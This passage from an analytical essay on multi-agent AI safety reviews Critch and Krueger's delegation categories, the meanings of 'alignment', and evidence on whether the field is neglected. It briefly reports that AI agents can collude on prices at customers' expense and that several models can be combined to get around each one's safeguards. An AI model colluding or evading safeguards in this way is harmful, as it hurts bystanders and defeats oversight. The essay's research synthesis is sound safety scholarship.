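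Critch and Krueger leave out AI principals for a good reason, which is to keep humans accountable for what they delegate. Arbel and colleagues agree that the law must be able to trace an AI system's actions to a person, but argue that tracing them won't be enough. A careful owner may be unable to predict or monitor everything an agent does. We can describe AI systems as delegators without excusing their owners, and doing so makes it easier to find the step where an instruction went wrong.

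People who are affected but delegate nothing are harder to include. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' access to data and services, adapts a legal scheme in which a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the result. A hotel guest who has paid for a room is an obligee, but a neighbor kept awake by the hotel's deliveries is not, even if an AI agent scheduled the deliveries.

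Critch and Krueger do consider everyone when they define misalignment by whether humanity survives. Their definition covers the extinction of bystanders but not smaller harms to them, such as Ana and Rui's guests paying too much. A count of stakeholders can't show whether agents that serve all their owners well do so at someone else's expense.

### Kinds that change

If the multiplicity thesis is right, a powerful AI system won't stay in single/single delegation for long. A solution designed for one kind of delegation may then no longer fit how the system is used soon after researchers complete it. The safety lead in the nine-agent teams worked partly because it could change every coder's files. If the owner connected the team to a supplier's agents, the lead would have no authority over them, and the earlier tests would no longer measure the safety of the whole group.

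Critch and Krueger answer that methods can remain useful after the setting they were developed for changes. An agent still has to understand its own user after other users and agents arrive. They also think that policy could influence which kind of delegation the world ends up with. If relationships between very powerful AI systems prove too complex to make safe, researchers could advise governments to allow only one such system or none. A world with one system serving everybody would have multi/single delegation, though keeping it that way would require preventing the sales and copying that the thesis predicts.

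A change in the kind of delegation also doesn't always change the problem. If a company sells a second booking assistant to another traveller and the two assistants never affect each other, the company has gone from single/single to multi/multi delegation, but neither traveller needs a new safety method. Developers would do better to list the conditions a method depends on, such as a single owner, a shared reward or the power to change every agent, and check whether they still hold.

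### Two meanings of "alignment"

Some writers use "alignment" for the whole problem, which makes Critch and Krueger's contrast seem partly a matter of definition. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) says that AI is truly aligned with human moral values only if individuals, organisations, nations and the world are also aligned with one another. Carichon and colleagues call an agent holistically aligned if it works towards shared tasks with other agents, respects the variety of users' values and protects humanity's well-being. Under definitions like these, an economy of loyal agents would be misaligned if it harmed humanity.

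Critch recognises this broad use and thinks its aim deserves a name, such as "civilizational alignment", but he keeps "alignment" for the narrower sense because that is the usual sense in technical work.

Confusing the two has misled at least one reader. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post about Critch's Future of Life Institute interview, says its writer had assumed that solving alignment would prevent an existential catastrophe. After hearing the interview, the writer realised that a solution for one system and one user might not be enough.

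In the broad sense of "alignment", the claim that alignment would prevent catastrophe is close to true by definition, so we can't use it to decide which research would help. We can avoid the word by asking whether AI systems that each serve their own user would also be safe together. Agreeing on a definition would end only part of the dispute between Critch and Christiano, who also disagreed about who should work on coordination.

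### Other ways of sorting the same cases

Other schemes start from a different distinction. Hammond and colleagues sort failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the agenda that launched the field, distinguishes "vertical" coordination, which has one clear principal, from "horizontal" coordination, which has several principals whose preferences should count.

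Classifications by level of society are based on whose values apply. The 2023 framework has four levels, from individuals and families up to the whole world. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 publications, has three: universal values, the values of nations and industries, and the values of particular organisations. It leaves out individuals' values.

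The table applies these schemes to Ana's and Rui's agents when both keep their prices high.

| Scheme | Label | What it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Multi/multi | Use methods that don't need a common owner | Whether the agents compete or collude |
| Type of failure | Collusion, if the guests' interests count | Make it harder for the agents to cooperate | Who has the power to do this |
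| Vertical or horizontal | Horizontal | Study bargaining, trust and commitment | The guests, who pay when the hotels cooperate |
| Level of society | Organisation and nation | Involve the hotels and competition authorities | How the agents affect each other |

Only sorting by type of failure shows whether more cooperation would help or harm. But to sort this way, someone first has to decide whose interests count and work out what could go wrong, whereas an owner sorting by number can usually count the people and agents before switching anything on. Sorting by level of society is most useful for deciding who should act.

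Numbers also predict safety poorly. When Srinivasan and colleagues replaced one agent with nine on the sepsis task, safety fell sharply with some models and hardly at all with others. An owner who moves from single/single to single/multi delegation has good reason to test again, but can't predict the result from the change in number.

The vertical/horizontal distinction is the closest to Critch and Krueger's scheme. It still distinguishes one principal from several but doesn't count AI systems, so it avoids the disputes about copies, weights and personas. However, it classifies both one agent and a team of nine with the same owner as vertical, even when the team's program is far less safe.

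## How neglected the many-AI problems were, and whether that has changed

Most of the experiments on groups of language-model agents described so far date from 2024 or later, so Critch and Krueger could not draw on them in 2020. Whether these experiments show that researchers no longer neglect the many-AI problems depends on what "neglect" means.

A research area can lack papers, people or money. It can also lack progress, if researchers know less than society needs them to know. An area can have one of these shortages without the others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) mentions a UK government agency that put £59 million into AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. In two and a half years, three leading AI companies published only two papers in the whole category that includes such work. An area can gain papers and fall further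 behind if companies release new systems faster than researchers learn to make them safe.

### Critch's scores for 2015, 2020 and 2030

In the November 2020 essay on research areas, Critch scored ten areas out of 10 for neglect in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. The scores mainly compare progress with need. For example, Critch described human-robot interaction as established and lively, but gave it a 4 for 2020 because he wanted the whole field of AI to move towards it. He would have given it a 3 based on size alone.

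| Research area | Simplest setting | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to changing conditions | Zero/single | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | Single/single | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 5 | 4 | 3 |
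| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 7 | 5 |

These scores are one person's judgements, which Critch calls "entirely subjective". They also give only limited support to the idea that many-party problems were the most neglected in 2020. Agent foundations scored highest that year, and accountability, the only multi/multi area, came second with 7. But interpretability scored higher than computational social choice, and the four single/single areas averaged 4, the same as the two multi/single areas. In the forecast for 2030, the single/single areas average 2.25 and the multi/single areas average 3, while accountability scores 5.

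One reason the pattern isn't clearer is that Critch scored only areas in which groups of researchers were already publishing. A problem without an organised research field could not get a score, however neglected it was. This may be why the table has no single/multi row.

The scores can also hide gaps within an area. Critch gave robustness only 3 for 2020, but he noted that a paper by the computer scientist Tom Dietterich on how human institutions stay robust had just eight citations. He also gave fairness 3, but called research on fairness for the safety of society as a whole "quite neglected".

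The same caution applies to multi-agent reinforcement learning. Critch rated contributions to it only 2 out of 10 for helping existential safety, because he thought companies would mostly use them to run large groups of machines. If its neglect score does fall to 0, many researchers will be training AI systems to interact, but they may not be making those interactions safe.

### Why few researchers took up the many-AI problems

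Researchers had their own reasons for starting with one system, and commercial incentives also favored that choice. Critch points out that advertisers had always needed to know what people want. Delaney and colleagues add that training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also made AI systems more useful. This training also protects a company's reputation, because it makes a chatbot less likely to offend users.

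Preventing harm to outsiders earns much less. In the hotel example, Ana would lose money with an agent that refused to keep prices up, so she has little reason to pay for one. Extinction is the extreme case. Critch and Krueger quote a 2007 paper by Matheny that calls extinction risks "market failures", because someone who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit.

This explanation fits some many-AI problems better than others. An owner whose agents get in each other's way will pay for agents that work together, and Delaney and colleagues expect the ability to cooperate to become valuable as companies deploy more agents. Profit therefore gives companies a reason to study teams of agents with one owner, but much less reason to study harms to people who own none of the agents.

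When a single AI system fails, people can usually trace the failure to its developer, whose reputation suffers. Delaney and colleagues note that when harm comes from the interaction of several companies' systems, it may not be obvious whom to blame. When blame is unclear, governments find it difficult to write effective rules, and companies feel less pressure to do the research.

Critch made a similar point about side effects. Most legal systems can define and punish a harm more easily when one party is responsible for it, so he expected harms with several causes to get too little attention. He also thought the technical problem was harder, because an agent that has to keep track of other agents has less capacity left to consider bystanders.

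Researchers also lacked suitable tools. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers align language models and test their honesty and refusals with one agent and one user at a time. To compare teams of agents with single agents, the researchers built their own software, magelab, in which an experimenter sets each agent's model, role, tools, contacts and first tasks in one file. They have released it, but so far it works directly only with Anthropic's kit for building agents.

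A lack of tools can't fully explain the neglect, because DeepMind published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies among agents, in 2021. In 2025, Carichon and colleagues still saw an urgent need for simulations and benchmarks that test whether groups of agents respect human values.

The research that did exist was scattered. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one of several attempts to gather it, names seven fields that each study part of the subject, from game theory to cybersecurity. The vocabulary also differs. Carichon and colleagues note that some researchers on multi-agent systems use "alignment" to mean making agents' goals fit one another, whereas safety researchers use it to mean making AI follow human intentions.

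Antitrust law may discourage work that requires several companies. Two developers might have to test their systems together to find out whether a safety method works when their agents interact. Delaney and colleagues warn that joint testing could raise antitrust concerns, cost more and expose trade secrets. They add that the law often lets companies cooperate when the public benefits, as in setting standards. They also note that several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which exists to help them cooperate on safety. Antitrust law can't explain why a company would neglect teams made up entirely of its own agents, or why university researchers would.

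These explanations all come from reasoning about incentives, and later work only partly fits them. *Aligning AI Teams*, which has two co-authors from Anthropic, is about AI teams with one owner, where the commercial motive is strongest. But Anthropic and Microsoft have also run experimental markets in which the agents represented different people, so both companies have worked on the multi/multi case despite the weak incentives.

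### The forecast for multi-agent learning and accountability

Critch expected multi-agent reinforcement learning to keep growing because it helps train AI systems. Agents that learn by playing against one another face harder opponents as they improve, so they keep having more to learn. He also predicted that the most likely use of the research would be to help companies deploy "fleets of rapidly interacting machines".

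Companies now run such fleets, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem. But a fleet of language models doesn't have to learn as a group. In the nine-agent teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, every agent ran on a model that had already been trained, and the agents coordinated through assigned tasks and shared files. Critch was right that industry would want fleets, but it is less clear that industry got them from the research area he scored.

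He also doubted that multi-agent learning would become more "civic-minded" unless the field changed its thinking. Five years later, Carichon and colleagues described much the same imbalance. They wrote that researchers had made significant progress on how agents interact and pursue objectives together, but had given "far less attention" to whether agents in groups stay aligned with human values.

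For accountability, Critch forecast a modest improvement, from 7 to 5. In 2020 he saw almost no public rules on what a technology company could build inside its own laboratory. Drug companies, by contrast, needed certification before developing synthetic viruses, and had to follow standard safety procedures and accept outside audits. He thought AI companies would eventually need something similar.

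Interest in accountability has grown since then. Researchers have proposed ways to trace an agent's actions to a person and to limit the permissions that agents pass on. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), the statement by Casper and colleagues discussed earlier, has a companion report with ten principles for managing risks from AI agents, including traceable identity and auditability. But these proposals and principles are still a long way from working audits.

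Nobody appears to have repeated Critch's scoring, so his forecast that accountability would lag behind multi-agent learning is plausible but untested. Some progress on accountability would not refute the forecast, because he expected some.

### Safety papers at three companies

The best baseline for published work comes from Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked at one of the companies. They searched the preprint server arXiv for safety-related terms in titles, read the titles and abstracts, and assigned each of the 80 papers to the single category that fit it best.

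Human feedback had 31 papers, the mechanisms inside models had 19, robustness had 10 and safety evaluations had 9. The other categories had three or fewer each, and multi-agent safety had none. Delaney and colleagues were looking for multi-agent safety work, since they had drawn their categories partly from Critch and Krueger's 2020 report.

Delaney and colleagues say that their count of zero understates what the companies were doing. DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and its staff had contributed to studies of norms and cooperation. These studies were left out of the count for reasons such as a first author from elsewhere or a title, like "Melting Pot 2.0", without the keywords used to search for safety research.

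Delaney and colleagues cite four of these papers from the period as relevant, or probably relevant, to multi-agent safety. Including them would give multi-agent safety 4 papers out of 84, or about 5 per cent. Four is slightly more than the three papers each on honesty and on power-seeking, but still about one-eighth of the number on human feedback.

The count has other weaknesses. Companies don't publish all their research, and a coding error left some relevant papers out of the report until Delaney and colleagues corrected it. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a post about the count, looked through the entries in an area they knew and assumed that all the data was "fairly noisy". But noise of this kind is unlikely to hide a large body of multi-agent safety work at the three companies.

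Repeating the count today could easily miss the change since 2024. *Aligning AI Teams* has a first author at Harvard, so it would count only if it appeared on Anthropic's website. Measuring the trend would require including papers with a company co-author in any position and recounting the earlier years the same way.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI, or about one in eight. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. The total alone doesn't show what share of the safety papers were about multi-agent safety, or whether that share rose.

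### How experts rated multi-agent research

A survey can show which areas experts want to expand, even if it can't show how much work is going on. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate up to 105 technical areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents gave each area they knew a score from 1 to 5 on two questions:

- importance, meaning whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion;
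- tractability, meaning whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get an overall score out of 25. The table shows the areas closest to the many-party problems, with the monitoring of single or multiple agents for comparison.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
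| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 6 or 7 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between different values | 4.50 | 4.00 | 18.00 | 4 |
| 11 | Safety and unexpected behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |

Every area in the multi-agent category ranked in the top 30 of 76. Only one other category, tests for dangers in particular fields such as biology, ranked entirely in the top 30. O'Brien and colleagues left another 29 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings.

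The exact positions mean little with so few raters. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent evaluations had given an importance score one point lower, the area would have fallen from 18.35 to 17.76 overall and from seventh place to tenth. The raters were also not a random sample. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, and about one in ten of the 515 people invited took part. Participants were asked to rate what they knew, so many of those who rated multi-agent research probably work on it.

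The survey therefore gives modest evidence that specialists saw multi-agent safety as a good place for extra money by early 2025. A field can score highly and still be severely neglected. Neglect may even raise its score, since an extra $10 million achieves more in a field that has had little funding. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders pay for multi-agent testbeds within two years, along with independent tests of dangerous abilities and better tools for oversight.

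### Field reviews

A yearly review of technical safety research now also gives the subject its own section. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in the series, covers the year to the end of November 2025. According to its *Methodology*, this edition added a section called "Multi-agent First", along with sections on other subjects such as model specifications and training data.

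The review links to about 800 papers, posts and organisations, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The reviewers say that they searched harder and that the field also grew, by around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360, so most of the other 440 probably came from the more thorough search or from broader coverage.

The search terms matter too. The reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 safety researchers. They added forum posts, conference pages and other people's lists of links. A study of two pricing programs that uses none of the three terms could be missed, even though it bears directly on what happens when many people delegate to many AIs. A simple search for "multi-agent" would include too much, because it would return every paper on making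 teams of agents faster or more capable. There appears to be no published arXiv count that avoids both problems.

### People and money

Less is publicly known about how many people work on multi-agent safety. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that the equivalent of 100 or more full-time researchers worked on evaluating AI systems' abilities and dangers, a large, established area. A similar figure for multi-agent safety would be hard to interpret, since much of the work comes from people with other main jobs. Delaney and colleagues noted in 2024 that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a non-profit that funds research in the area. They took this as a sign that company leaders were more interested in multi-agent risks than their publications suggested, though it doesn't show how much staff time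 the companies gave to the problem.

Funders now ask for multi-agent safety research by name. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals, *Multi-Agent Security*, seeks work on weaknesses that only groups of AI systems have, and on how someone could combine several systems to get around the safeguards on each. One of the three aims of the research agenda at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, is to oversee AI systems that surpass humans and to address multi-agent risks.

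These calls show that money is available, but not how much. Even if we knew the total, we would need to compare it with spending on the rest of AI safety, which is hard to track. The 2025 field review stopped collecting public funding figures. O'Brien and colleagues report that the foundation Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million across 21 areas of safety research in 2025 and had earlier given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks. A few million dollars would be a lot for a field as small as multi-agent safety, but it could still be a minor share of such budgets.

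### More capable teams and safer teams

Research on teams of agents can grow without safety research growing too. Most tools for building agent teams are meant to get more work done. Some research also improves safety, since a method that helps agents understand each other's messages can prevent accidents as well as make the team more productive.

A 2025 survey of value alignment in multi-agent systems by Zeng and colleagues provides some evidence on the balance. It compares its coverage with that of twelve earlier surveys on language models and agents, and the subjects of those earlier surveys change over the years.

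| Year | Earlier surveys compared | Cover multi-agent systems | Cover multi-agent systems and alignment methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Attention moved quickly from single models to groups, but three of the four surveys on groups covered how agents interact and what people use them for, rather than methods for aligning them. Zeng and colleagues chose the twelve surveys as representative examples, so these counts can't measure the whole literature. The pattern does match what Carichon and colleagues reported that year.

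It also explains how Zeng and colleagues could draw on more than 200 publications and still write that few studies had specifically addressed value alignment in multi-agent systems. Their sources include work on ethical principles, uses of AI agents and the alignment of single models, so counting them would greatly overestimate the amount of multi-agent safety research.

### Whether the field is still underexplored

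Several recent papers still describe the area as neglected. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls its problems "understudied". Outside the work on collusion, Carichon and colleagues could name only one study that stressed aligning the actions of agents in groups with human moral values. In 2026, Srinivasan and colleagues wrote that multi-agent alignment "remains ripe for exploration".

People who introduce new work have a reason to call its subject neglected, and these claims come without counts of existing studies. Srinivasan and colleagues support theirs with a citation from 2019, but the same paragraph of their paper describes seven studies, all from 2024 or later, of how groups of AI agents fail or do harm. One found that an attacker can combine two individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither does reliably alone. Another found that teams of agents exploit unknown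 software flaws substantially more often than single agents do. The complaints from 2025 also predate many experiments on pricing, markets and teamwork, which researchers published in 2026.

Still, a field can grow quickly and remain underexplored if much work is left to do. Seven studies are many more than none, but few for a technology that companies already sell.

### Whether the share of effort rose or only the total

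Multi-agent safety research has clearly grown since 2021. It now has its own research agendas, a section in the main yearly review, calls from funders and experiments by AI companies. The largest change may be in single/multi delegation, which had no established research area in Critch's table and an empty cell for control in the 2020 grid. Researchers have since tested how to organise a team of agents with one owner so that it behaves as safely as a single agent.

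A larger total doesn't guarantee a larger share, because the rest of AI safety grew too. If the whole field grew by 20 per cent a year for five years, it became about 2.5 times as large:

1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5

A topic with four papers in the first year would then need more than ten in the last for its share to rise. Multi-agent safety probably grew enough, since it started from so little and specialists rated it highly by 2025. But this is an inference from scattered signs, and no count has followed the same set of authors or institutions from 2021 to 2026. The evidence on people and money is too thin to show whether multi-agent safety's share of either has risen or fallen.

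The improvement is more doubtful on Critch's own measure, which compares progress with need. The need has grown with the spread of agent teams, and Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear sign that more capable models close the safety gap between a team and a single agent. Progress has also been uneven. Researchers have tested remedies for teams with one owner and found some that work. For agents with competing owners, most experiments so far have measured how things go wrong, and the main proposals for preventing it, such as limits on the data that rivals' pricing agents can see, still need someone outside the market to enforce them.
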